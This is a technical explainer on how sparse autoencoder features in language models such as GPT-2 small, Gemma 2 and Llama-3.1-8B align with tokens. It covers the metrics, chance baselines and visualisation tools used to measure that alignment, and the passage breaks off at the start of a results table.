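# How sparse autoencoder features align with tokens, and what their decoder directions show

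## Background: tokens, sparse autoencoders and decoder directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a language model. It rewrites each activation, a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers, as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name. They call the units of an SAE features, and many features track a single word or a piece of one.

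### From token to prediction

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 tokens in GPT-2). When a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, reads a token such as "Barack", it looks up the token's row in an embedding matrix. This row, the token embedding, becomes the starting value of a vector that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. GPT-2 also adds a vector for the token's position in the text. Each position has its own residual stream vector.

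Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier positions, and an MLP layer, which then works on each position separately. Both read from the residual stream by a linear projection and write to it by adding their output. So the vector at any depth is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far, and what one layer writes stays unless a later layer cancels it. After the last block, the model multiplies the vector by a second matrix, the unembedding, to produce one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction for the next token.

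So the vector above "Barack" starts out as a record of the current token and should end up pointing to "Obama". Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers. It can only embed a token and unembed it, so the best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which. They therefore warn against treating the unembedding as the inverse of the embedding, because the two matrices together should turn "Barack" into "Obama", not back into "Barack".

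### The autoencoder

The individual coordinates of the residual stream need not mean anything, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix that touches it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The superposition hypothesis is that a model represents more things than it has dimensions by giving each its own direction and relying on only a few being present at once. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, therefore approximated each activation as a fixed bias plus a weighted sum of directions, with most weights at zero. They worked on the MLP activations of a one-layer transformer, but the same decomposition applies to the residual stream.

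An SAE computes it in two steps:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, with $d$ numbers, and $z$ holds the feature activations, $m$ of them, with $m$ much larger than $d$. The function $\sigma$ is the activation rule, which sets most of $z$ to zero, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. If $d_i$ denotes column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the second equation says that $\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$. Training minimises

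$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

where $S$ is a penalty on having many or large feature activations and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Some activation rules enforce sparsity directly and need no penalty.

In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom (2024) trained SAEs on the smallest GPT-2 model, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. Each SAE has 24,576 features, of which an average of 12 to 71 are active at each position, depending on the layer.

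Most training recipes hold the decoder columns at length one. As Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, explain, an SAE could otherwise shrink its feature activations, lengthen its decoder columns to match, and so lower a penalty on activation size without changing the reconstruction. With unit columns, $d_i$ carries only a direction and $z_i$ carries all the strength. (Some papers call the units latents, and keep "feature" for whatever the language model itself represents.)

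Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, list fourteen SAE variants with five activation rules among them. Four of these rules recur in the work on token features:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero and keeps the rest, and training adds a penalty on the sum of the activations.
- Top-k, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to language models, keeps the k largest activations at each position and sets the others to zero, so that squared error is the main training loss.
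- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the n × k largest activations across a batch of n positions during training and switches to one fixed threshold afterwards.
- JumpReLU, in the version of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, keeps an activation only if it exceeds a threshold that training sets separately for each feature, with a penalty on the number of active features.

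### Why a feature has two directions

Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the feature's encoder direction, $e_i$. The SAE takes the inner product of $e_i$ with the activation, adds a bias and applies the activation rule, so $e_i$ determines when the feature is active. The decoder direction $d_i$ determines what the feature contributes once it is. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, accordingly define a feature as the pair, one direction that reads from the residual stream and one that writes into it, and point out that either may carry an interpretable signal without the other. (They write the matrices the other way round, so their encoder directions are columns and their decoder directions rows.)

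A feature's encoder direction can differ from its decoder direction because the difference reduces interference from similar features. Suppose, in two dimensions, that one feature has the decoder direction (1, 0) and a similar one has (0.8, 0.6). If the first feature's encoder direction were also (1, 0), it would give 0.8 whenever the second feature was present alone with strength one. An encoder direction of (1, −4/3), about 53 degrees away from the decoder direction, still gives 1 for the first feature but gives 0 for the second. The forum author k uhlig quotes a similar explanation from a team that found such offsets in its trained SAEs, which is that where decoder directions are closely related, the encoder directions shift apart and prevent crosstalk.

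### Cosine similarity in many dimensions

Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how closely two directions align. It is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and equals 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Two random directions in a space of 768 or 4,096 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. In $d$ dimensions, their cosine has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.036 for 768 dimensions and 0.016 for 4,096. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore about 5.5 standard deviations from zero in GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, and nearly 13 in a model with 4,096. A single pair of random directions is very unlikely to have a cosine that large in either model.

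A cosine of 0.2 is still a weak resemblance. The square of the cosine is the share of one unit vector's squared length that lies along the other, which is 4 per cent at 0.2 and about half at 0.7. A decoder direction can therefore match a token embedding far better than chance even when most of its squared length lies in other directions.

The chance level is higher in practice for two reasons. First, finding a feature's best match in the whole vocabulary means taking the largest of some 50,000 cosines, which is around 0.15 for random directions in 768 dimensions. Second, real embeddings are not random. Elhage and colleagues found that in models with a wide residual stream, embeddings and unembeddings are concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions. Directions that share a smaller space typically have cosines larger in magnitude than $1/\sqrt{d}$.

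### Three things called "tied"

The word "tied" turns up constantly in this literature, for three separate arrangements.

Some language models have tied embeddings, meaning they use one matrix as both token embedding and unembedding. GPT-2 and Gemma 2 do this, while Llama-3.1-8B has a separate matrix for each. In GPT-2, a decoder direction close to the embedding of "Obama" is therefore also close to the vector that raises the logit of "Obama", so the match alone doesn't show whether the feature represents "the current token is Obama" or "the next token will be Obama". In Llama-3.1-8B, a direction can be close to one of these vectors but not the other.

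An SAE can be built with its encoder and decoder tied, so that each feature has the same direction in both. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be much the same as the one that defines it. Tying also halved memory use and left no doubt about which direction to interpret, and they saw no loss of performance on residual stream data. Bricken and colleagues left the two matrices free, and most later SAEs have done the same, though the encoder often starts as a copy of the decoder. Even with tied weights, what activates a feature can differ from its effect on the output, because later layers still process what the feature adds. For example, Cunningham and colleagues describe a feature that is active on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowers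 the logit for a following "s".

In an SAE with a hard-tied decoder, the experimenter sets the decoder equal to the language model's token embedding matrix and freezes it, so training can change only the encoder. Each feature therefore corresponds to a token by construction. The equations of an ordinary SAE don't involve tokens, so any match between its features and the vocabulary results from training.

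### The public collections

Training SAEs on every layer of a large model takes a lot of compute, so most studies of token features rely on a few published collections. Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small are called res-jb. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, has more than 400 SAEs in its main release and more than 30 million features. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) consists of 256 SAEs, two widths at four places in each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark, includes over 200 SAEs of seven types trained on the same two models, which lets others vary the activation rule while holding the language model fixed.

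| Collection | Language model | Residual stream dimensions | Features per SAE | Activation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| res-jb | GPT-2 small | 768 | 24,576 | ReLU |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B; three layers of 27B | 2,304 (2B), 3,584 (9B) | 16,384 to about 1 million | JumpReLU |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 32,768 or 131,072 | top-k in training, then JumpReLU |
| SAEBench | Gemma 2 2B (layer 12), Pythia-160M (layer 8) | 2,304 and 768 | about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 | seven types, including all four rules above |

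Llama Scope has two entries because He and colleagues trained its autoencoders with top-k and then replaced the fixed count with a threshold, chosen so that k features are active on average. Google has since published Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, 2026).

Many of these SAEs are also on Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up a feature and the text that activates it. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 3.9 million features from the site, across six language models, for *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*

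The res-jb and Gemma Scope collections number layers differently, which matters a lot for token features. According to Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB* page, the input to the layer 0 SAE in res-jb is the residual stream before the first transformer block, which contains only token embeddings and position vectors. Gemma Scope's layer 0 comes after the first block, when attention has already mixed in information from other positions. Finding that layer 0 is full of token features is therefore almost inevitable in res-jb but would be more informative in Gemma Scope. Even in res-jb, the SAE cannot have one feature for every token, because it has fewer than half as many features as GPT-2 has tokens.

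### What a match could mean

If a feature from the middle of one of these models has a decoder direction close to the embedding of "Barack", the model isn't necessarily keeping track of that token at that depth, and later layers may not use the direction. SAEs are trained to have low reconstruction error with few active features. As Bricken and colleagues remark of their own method, training doesn't use information about how a direction affects the model's output. The architecture puts the token's embedding in the residual stream, so an SAE can lower its error by copying the embedding even if no later layer still uses it.

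Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE of infinite width could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature at a time, and would explain nothing. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some basic sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Token features raise a narrower version of that question, which is what researchers learn about a model when they find that a feature matches a token. Token features also have the unusual advantage that the vocabulary is known in advance, so a proposed match is easy to check.

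## How token alignment is measured and pictured

Researchers can check whether a feature matches a token by running text through the language model and recording which tokens activate the feature, or by comparing the feature's weights with the model's embedding and unembedding matrices. The activation results depend on the text used. Comparing weights requires no text, but a match between two directions doesn't show that the feature is ever active on the token.

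### Gap ratio and lexical purity

Cho and colleagues call a feature single-token if one vocabulary item and its variants dominate its activations. They start from the 20 top activating tokens that Neuronpedia stores for each feature. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the highest and second-highest activations in that list, the gap ratio is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}$$

Lexical purity is the share of the list's $k$ slots that the most frequent token fills, where $t_i$ is the token in slot $i$:

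$$\text{purity} = \max_t \frac{|\{i : t_i = t\}|}{k}$$

Before comparing tokens, they strip the leading space and ignore case, and their code also merges inflected forms of the same stem.

A hypothetical feature has its highest activation, 10, on "Paris" and its next highest, 6, on "Lyon". Its gap ratio is (10 − 6)/10 = 0.4. If 14 of the 20 slots hold "Paris", "paris" or "PARIS", its purity is 0.7. The feature then passes the main thresholds of Cho and colleagues, a gap ratio of at least 0.3 and a purity of at least 0.6. They also require the top token to begin with a space, which excludes fragments from the middle of words.

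Filtering by the gap ratio can exclude the features that researchers want to find. If the list's slots hold separate occurrences in text, a feature with an activation of 10 on every "Paris" has $v_1 = v_2$ and a gap of zero. Listing each vocabulary item only once avoids this problem, but a purity of 0.6 would then require twelve variants of the same word, and few words have that many.

The gap threshold is also a weak filter against chance. For random activation profiles over 20 tokens, Cho and colleagues put the 99th percentile of the gap at 0.77. Their threshold is far below that, so it lets through more than 1 per cent of random profiles, and probably far more. This makes it lenient, although they cite the 0.77 figure as a sign that it is conservative. Purity and the whole-word rule therefore have to do most of the filtering.

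Purity depends on how readily one counts variants as the same token. One example is a feature for "Parks" with a purity of 0.64, whose top activations include "parking" and "Recreation", so "single-token" often means a family of words. With 20 slots, purity should be a multiple of 0.05, so values such as 0.64 and 0.81 suggest that the code departs from the formula. The length of the list matters too. Cutting it from ten slots to five raised the number of qualifying features in GPT-2 small from 164 to 219.

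Both measures use only a feature's highest activations. A feature could have its 20 highest activations on "Paris" and still be weakly active on thousands of other place names. It could also be inactive on "Paris" everywhere outside sports reports, and so miss most occurrences of the word, but still have a purity of 1. The cutoffs also don't carry over between collections. Gap ratios reach 0.76 in Gemma Scope but only 0.17 in Llama Scope, and Cho and colleagues attribute the difference to the conversion from top-k to an activation threshold after training. A cutoff of 0.3 therefore selects almost no Llama Scope features, whatever they represent.

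### Nearest tokens and projections

Measures based on weights avoid that problem. Let $w_v$ be the embedding of token $v$ and $u_v$ its unembedding vector. The nearest-token score comes from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VASAE*, a method for training SAEs whose decoder directions stay close to token embeddings:

$$s_i = \max_v \cos(d_i, w_v)$$

Each feature is named after the token that gives the maximum. Every direction has a nearest token, so the name means little without the score. The score involves only the decoder, so it does not show when the feature is active. Zhang and colleagues treat the name as a starting point for inspection. In their view, evidence about a feature's role has to come from its activations, its connections to other components, or interventions on it.

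A dictionary's alignment rate is the share of its features with a score of at least 0.8. Its coverage is the share of tokens in the vocabulary that name at least one of those features. A dictionary can have a high alignment rate and low coverage because many features can have the same name.

Cho and colleagues also use a version without the search, which computes the cosine between $d_i$ and the embedding of the token that activates the feature most. This token is chosen before any cosine is computed, so a random direction would score about zero on average, rather than the highest of some 50,000 cosines.

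Liu and Deng give every token two scores for each feature, one for each of the feature's directions:

$$\ell_E(v) = e_i \cdot w_v, \qquad \ell_U(v) = \text{norm}(d_i) \cdot u_v$$

The encoder–embedding projection $\ell_E$ is high for tokens whose embeddings would tend to activate the feature. The decoder–unembedding projection $\ell_U$ is high for tokens whose logits the feature raises when it is active. $\ell_U$ is the logit lens applied to a decoder direction. "Norm" stands for the normalisation the model applies before its unembedding.

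The encoder projection leaves out the feature's bias and everything earlier layers have added to the residual stream. At layer 20, for example, a feature could respond reliably to "Paris" through those additions even if $e_i$ is perpendicular to the token's embedding. The logit lens measures only the feature's direct effect on the output, so it misses any effect that passes through later layers. Setting a feature's activation to zero can test claims about its output but, as Liu and Deng point out, not claims about which inputs activate it.

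Two technical choices also affect the scores. In a forward pass, the model normalises the whole residual stream vector, so normalising one decoder direction alone is an approximation. Liu and Deng found that omitting the normalisation hardly changed the order of features, with average rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.99 depending on the layer, though they checked this on attention scores, not token scores. The projections are also inner products, so tokens with longer embeddings score higher. This effect should be modest in GPT-2 small, where *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) found an average embedding length of 3.96 with a standard deviation of 0.44.

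Cho and colleagues count a logit-lens match when the token with the highest $\ell_U$ is also the token that activates the feature most. Because GPT-2 has tied embeddings, such a match is mostly the same evidence as the cosine.

### Whether the top tokens belong together

A feature may relate to several tokens with something in common, such as different spellings of one word. To detect this, Liu and Deng started with 23 candidate metrics and kept three that correlated only moderately with each other. All three use the tokens with the highest projection scores.

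Edit similarity is the average, over all pairs among the top ten tokens, of

$$1 - \frac{D(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

where $D$ is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns $a$ into $b$. For "http" and "https" this gives 0.8. For "http" and "HTTP" it gives 0 unless one lowers the case first. Unrelated words can score well ("cat" and "car" get 0.67), while synonyms and translations score badly.

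Embedding similarity is the average cosine between the embeddings of the same ten tokens. It can detect related words with different spellings. For example, a feature in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B whose top tokens include "freezer", "ice" and "chilled" scores 0.42 on embedding similarity and 0.32 on edit similarity. The scale differs between models. According to Luisto, two arbitrary token embeddings have an average cosine of 0.27 in GPT-2 small and 0.06 in T5-base, which has the same number of dimensions.

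Top-100 entropy measures how far one token dominates. A softmax turns the 100 highest scores into probabilities $p_j$, and

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{100} p_j \ln p_j$$

is 0 when one token has all the probability and ln 100, about 4.6, when all 100 are equal. If one token's score is 10 points above 99 equal ones, $H$ is about 0.05. Halve every score, so that the lead is 5 points, and $H$ rises to about 2.5 although the feature's direction is the same. The entropy is therefore sensitive to normalisation. Liu and Deng report that without it most values crowd near the maximum. A low entropy doesn't show that the top token is meaningful, either, because a feature that raises one stray fragment would pass.

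None of these scores has a natural cutoff. In layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, each forms a continuous distribution, generally with a single peak. For the decoder projection, Liu and Deng set each threshold at the median of a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and call a feature semantic if it passes all three. Moving the thresholds from the 25th to the 75th percentile lowers the average share of semantic features in Gemma 2 9B from 50.5 to 10.0 per cent. The pattern across layers barely changes (the rank correlation with the original profile stays above 0.95), so comparisons between layers are more reliable than any single percentage.

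They also used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to judge whether a feature's top five tokens share one meaning. Its judgments agreed with the thresholds at an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But the comparison included only features that passed all three tests or failed all three, so it left out the hard cases.

Other measures describe a set of features. Cho and colleagues average the cosine over all pairs of decoder directions in a set $F$ with $n$ members:

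$$\text{sim}(F) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(d_i, d_j)$$

One way to compare neighbouring layers is to take the 50 leading principal directions of each layer's decoder and average the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. Identical subspaces score 1, while two random 50-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions score about 0.2 rather than 0.

### The best match that chance produces

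The chance level of the nearest-token score, around 0.15 in GPT-2 small, follows from the numbers of tokens and dimensions. The cosine $z$ between a random direction in $d$ dimensions and any fixed vector, such as a single token's vector, has a density proportional to $(1-z^2)^{(d-3)/2}$. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses this density as a baseline for text embeddings. For large $d$ it is close to a normal distribution with variance $1/d$, so the probability that the cosine exceeds $t$ falls off roughly as $e^{-dt^2/2}$.

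With $V$ tokens, the expected number of cosines above $t$ is about $V e^{-dt^2/2}$. The best match should lie near the value of $t$ at which this number is one:

$$V e^{-dt^2/2} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln V}{d}}$$

The tail of a normal distribution is somewhat thinner than $e^{-dt^2/2}$, and allowing for that lowers the estimate to

$$t \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\left(\sqrt{2\ln V} - \frac{\ln\ln V + \ln 4\pi}{2\sqrt{2\ln V}}\right)$$

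| Language model | Dimensions $d$ | Vocabulary $V$ | Simple estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 50,257 | 0.168 | 0.149 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | about 256,000 | 0.104 | 0.093 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | about 256,000 | 0.083 | 0.075 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 128,256 | 0.076 | 0.068 |

These baselines are for one feature, and in a whole dictionary some features will exceed them by chance. Out of 24,576 random directions in GPT-2 small's space, about 14 would have a cosine above 0.2 with some token. Looking for the most similar pair of features raises the baseline further, because $m$ features form $m(m-1)/2$ pairs. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) derives the limiting distribution of the smallest angle between any two random directions. For 24,576 random directions in 768 dimensions, the same approximation puts the largest cosine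 at about 0.21.

The calculation assumes that neither the feature nor the embeddings have a preferred direction. If the feature is random, clustered embeddings don't cause a problem. *Rank-Extreme Association of Gaussian Vectors and Low-Rank Detection* (Zhang, 2013) proves an upper bound of about $\sqrt{2 \ln V/d}$ for any arrangement of the $V$ vectors, and shows that evenly spread vectors reach it. The calculation becomes unreliable when the feature and the embeddings share a preferred direction, which is likely for a feature that an SAE has learned from the residual stream.

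The effect can be large in GPT-2 small. Its token embeddings have an average cosine of 0.27 with each other, so they share a common component, and a typical embedding has a cosine of about $\sqrt{0.27}$, or 0.52, with their mean direction. Suppose a feature has a cosine of 0.3 with that mean direction and is otherwise random. The shared component alone gives the feature a cosine of about 0.16 with every token in the vocabulary. Random variation adds about 0.12 for the closest token, which brings the nearest-token score to 0.28, nearly twice the baseline, even though the feature isn't specific to any token.

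One remedy is to subtract the mean embedding from every token embedding before taking cosines. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) does this, following a 2018 proposal by Mu and Viswanath, who also removed a few leading components that reflected word frequency more than meaning. The correction matters more for some models than for others. Of the six recent models that *Kronecker Embeddings* examines, GPT-OSS-120B has about 60 times as much of this unevenness as the next highest. A safer baseline would use random directions with the same mean and covariance as the SAE's decoder directions, which would account for any tendency of those directions to point the same way without needing a formula.

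### A detector with a ceiling

Because the gap ratio fails on Llama Scope, Cho and colleagues built a second detector from the weights alone. For each feature it works as follows:

1. Compute the cosine between the decoder direction and every token embedding.
2. Take the token with the highest cosine, $c_1$, as the feature's target, and let $c_2$ be the second-highest cosine.
3. Compute the gap ratio $(c_1 - c_2)/c_1$.
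4. Select the feature if this gap lies above the 99th percentile for its layer and $c_1$ is above 0.2, unless the target is whitespace or a special token.

The detector can select at most 1 per cent of a layer's features, which is 164 out of 16,384 or 328 out of 32,768. Cho and colleagues report 162 for two of the SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and exactly 328 for layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B. These counts reflect the detector's limit, so they don't estimate how many token features exist. If a layer had ten times as many, the detector would return the same number. As expected with this limit, the detector selects between 0.92 and 0.99 per cent of features in six of the eight 16,384-feature SAEs they compare at layer 12.

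A count well below the ceiling is more informative because it means that many of the features with the largest gaps failed the cosine test or had an excluded target. The test is stricter in Llama-3.1-8B, where a cosine of 0.2 is almost three times the chance level, than in GPT-2 small, where it is only a little above chance.

The gap requirement also excludes features for words that have several forms in the vocabulary. If a feature has a cosine of 0.60 with "Paris" preceded by a space and 0.57 with "Paris" without one, its gap is only 0.05, even if it clearly represents the city's name. The detector is better suited to finding a clean sample for experiments than to measuring how common such features are. In Llama-3.1-8B, all 2,872 features it selected were active on their target token at least once in 4,096 sequences. This is a weak test, because a feature that is active on hundreds of different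 tokens could also pass it.

### Feature pages and histograms

Most people first see token features on Neuronpedia, where each feature's page shows the text passages with its highest activations, with the active tokens highlighted, next to tables of the tokens whose logits the decoder direction raises and lowers most. The passages show what activates the feature and the tables show its direct effect on the output, so the two can differ without either being wrong. The page also has an explanation of the feature written by a language model. Cho and colleagues check their activation measures by counting how often the explanation contains the feature's top token. This check is not fully independent, because the explanation is usually based on the same top activations.

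A histogram of scores is the best way to see whether a threshold separates two groups or cuts through one. Zhang and colleagues plot nearest-token scores for GPT-2 small, where features from their own method cluster near 1 and those of a standard SAE score around 0.1 to 0.2. A dashed line marks 0.8, but the gap is so wide that a cutoff of 0.6 would give nearly the same split. A second line at 0.15 would have been useful, since the standard features score close to what chance alone produces. In Liu and Deng's histograms, every threshold falls inside a single hump, and features just above and below a threshold are nearly alike.

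### Maps in two dimensions

Drawing thousands of high-dimensional vectors on a page requires discarding almost all of their dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the two perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most. Cho and colleagues use these directions as the axes of a density surface for activation vectors in layer 0 of GPT-2 small. The height of the surface shows how many features lie near each point. Single-token features form a narrow peak, while the rest spread out widely.

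PCA can only shrink distances, so points that are far apart on the surface are also far apart in the full space, but points at the same spot may differ in every direction that the plot leaves out. The decoder directions of these single-token features have an average cosine of 0.103, or an angle of about 84 degrees, so the narrow peak represents features that are nearly perpendicular to one another. Cho and colleagues also use the distances between neighbouring decoder directions to estimate how many dimensions each group fills. They get about 60 for the single-token features and 118 for the others, so a plot with two axes can't show much of either group.

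UMAP, the usual method for mapping whole dictionaries, links each feature to its nearest neighbours and then arranges the points on a plane so that linked features end up close together. Tight clusters on such a map often contain similar features, but the distances between clusters, and their sizes and densities, are much less informative.

Any method of drawing decoder directions on a plane will distort some distances. In 768 dimensions, 768 perpendicular unit vectors are all the same distance apart, about 1.41, but on a plane at most three points can be equally far from one another. A map of nearly perpendicular decoder directions must therefore place some pairs close together and others far apart, even where the actual distances are almost equal. For example, a pair with a cosine of 0.1 is 1.34 apart and a perpendicular pair is 1.41 apart, yet the map may show the first pair close together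 and the second far apart.

Maps of large dictionaries are also crowded. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, criticise single-level maps such as Neuronpedia's for this, and propose a hierarchy in which a user selects a region of a coarse map to open a finer one. They demonstrate it on 36,864 features of the small model SmolLM2. They find a punctuation cluster, for example, that contains a rare feature for dashes and list markers. To make the map, they had a language model explain each feature from its top 16 contexts, then mapped embeddings of those explanations rather than the decoder directions. Two features are therefore close together on the map if their explanations are similar, even if their decoder directions are perpendicular. This makes the map useful for finding features, but not for judging how their decoder directions are arranged.

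### Heatmaps, token lists and definition trees

Zhang and colleagues use a heatmap to show token names in context. Columns are positions in a sentence, and rows are layers. Each cell holds the name of one feature, and the colour shows its activation. For a sentence about a café on Baker Street, names such as "located", "Street" and "corner" appear in the shallow and middle layers of GPT-2 small.

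The choice of feature for each cell goes a long way towards producing this picture. Up to 32 features are active at each position, and only those with a nearest-token score of at least 0.8 are eligible. Among these, the heatmap shows the feature whose activation is furthest above its own average over the sentence:

$$i_p = \arg\max_i\,(z_{p,i} - \bar{z}_i)$$

where $z_{p,i}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at position $p$ and $\bar{z}_i$ its average. Without the subtraction, a feature that is active throughout the sentence could fill a whole row. With it, the rule prefers features that are active at one position and quiet elsewhere, which is how a feature for a single word behaves. The heatmap is useful for finding examples, but it would look token-like even if most of the activation came from other features.

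Two further tools come from Watkins, who describes them in *Exploring SAE features in LLMs with definition trees and token lists* and applied them to SAEs on four layers of Gemma-2B, an earlier model than Gemma 2 2B. The token list ranks the vocabulary by closeness to a feature's encoder or decoder direction. Watkins found that a plain ranking by cosine returned much the same hundred tokens for every feature, namely those closest to the average of all embeddings. The common component accounts for at least part of this, since any feature that leans towards the average has a head start with the tokens nearest to it. Watkins's correction is to rank tokens by

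$$\frac{(1 - \cos(f, w_v))^{p}}{1 - \cos(\bar{w}, w_v)}$$

with the smallest values first, where $f$ is the feature's direction, $\bar{w}$ the average embedding and $p$ an exponent that the user chooses. Suppose $p$ is 1, and one token has a cosine of 0.20 with the feature and 0.7 with the average, while another has 0.18 and 0.4. The ratios are 2.7 and 1.4, so the second token now ranks higher.

To build a definition tree, Watkins scales the feature's direction to the typical distance between a token embedding and the average embedding, adds it to the average embedding, and overwrites the embedding of a rarely used token with the result. He then has the model complete a sentence that begins to define this "ghost token". At each step the tool follows the five most probable next tokens, and it drops a branch when the product of its probabilities becomes too small. The definitions were fitting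 for a layer 12 feature that is active on talk of mental images and insights, but only partly relevant for a layer 6 feature for brief remarks. The method places a direction from the middle of the model at its input, where it may not have the same meaning.

Both tools need adjustment for each feature, and a user who keeps changing the settings until the output looks right may be fitting it to their expectations. The lists work best for features that are active on a particular word or string of letters. For feature 777 in layer 10, the list lacked the numerals Watkins expected. A likely reason, offered by a commenter, is that the feature is active on a number only where the context suggests a year, and the embedding of "94" alone contains no context.

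## Counting features that are active on a single token

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues wrote that single-token features had looked like a bug. Many of the 512 features in their smallest dictionary were active on just one token, and seemed to be active on every occurrence of it. This was odd because the SAE was trained on the MLP layer of a one-layer transformer, and such a model can learn which token tends to follow another without using its MLP layer. The small dictionary had a single feature for "P" at the start of a word, while larger dictionaries had many, each active on "P" in a different context. Bricken and colleagues call these token-in-context features, and concluded that the small dictionary had merged them for lack of room. One large dictionary had more than a hundred features that responded mainly to "the", in different contexts.

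Neuronpedia has a similar feature from layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Its automatic explanation is "instances of the word 'the'", but it is active on only 0.14 per cent of tokens, while "the" makes up roughly 5 per cent of the words in English text. The tokens whose logits it raises most include "amount", "likelihood" and "severity", so it probably activates on "the" before something measurable. A survey based only on the tokens that activate each feature most strongly can't distinguish this feature from one that is active on every "the".

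### Testing one layer with isolated tokens

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, estimated how much of the res-jb SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small follows simple input statistics. They gave the model each token in its vocabulary on its own, preceded only by the marker that opens a text, and found that 76 per cent of the features became active on at least one token. They then checked whether these tokens predicted what activates the same features in longer texts. The token that activated a feature most strongly on its own matched for 39 per cent of these features, and at least one token matched for 66 per cent. These are about 30 and 50 per cent of all features in the SAE. Overall, they estimated that 35 to 45 per cent of features reconstruct common single tokens, and put the figure for common pairs of tokens at almost 70 per cent.

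The test is easy to pass. A feature for "the" before a measurable quantity could also be active on "the" alone, and it would then count as following a single token. Any positive activation counts too, although Dooms and Wilhelm themselves advise setting a minimum, because a weak activation probably means the feature has detected nothing. The forum version of *Tokenized SAEs* adds that a feature may respond to an isolated token only because the token comes at the start of the text.

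Dooms and Wilhelm also labelled the first 21 features of the same SAE by hand. They labelled nine as responding to a single token, such as "told", "With" or the fragment "Ste", and another four as responding to a small set of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years". The sample is small, so nine out of 21 is compatible with about 25 to 63 per cent of the SAE's features, but it agrees with the larger test. According to *Tokenized SAEs*, Gao and colleagues found a comparable group in large top-k SAEs, where about a quarter of the features are strongly active on select tokens and the rest are active more broadly.

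The share can be higher still among features that researchers select for another purpose. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took the 100 features whose activations differed most between written reasoning and other text, for each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of the tokens that activated each feature most strongly into text that contained no reasoning, and 45 to 90 per cent of the features became active. These percentages don't estimate how common token features are in a whole dictionary, because the selection favours features for words such as "wait" that are typical of written reasoning. Ma and colleagues classified each feature by its strongest response to several ways of inserting tokens, which makes a positive result more likely. A feature that responds to inserted tokens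 may also respond to a dozen different ones rather than to a single one.

### The survey of 3.9 million features

The largest count comes from Cho and colleagues, who covered GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Gemma 3 1B, Llama-3.1-8B and a version of the Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model. They group the SAEs into three families. The first combines res-jb with Gemma Scope, although these have different activation rules and read the residual stream at different points. The second is Llama Scope. These two families alone account for the 3.93 million features in the count, so the third, a set of BatchTopK SAEs, appears only in the experiments on causal effects.

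In GPT-2 small they found 364 single-token features with the criteria described earlier (a gap ratio of at least 0.3, a purity of at least 0.6 and a leading space). Some examples from layer 0:

| Top token | Gap ratio | Purity | Share of tokens on which it is active | Other top tokens |
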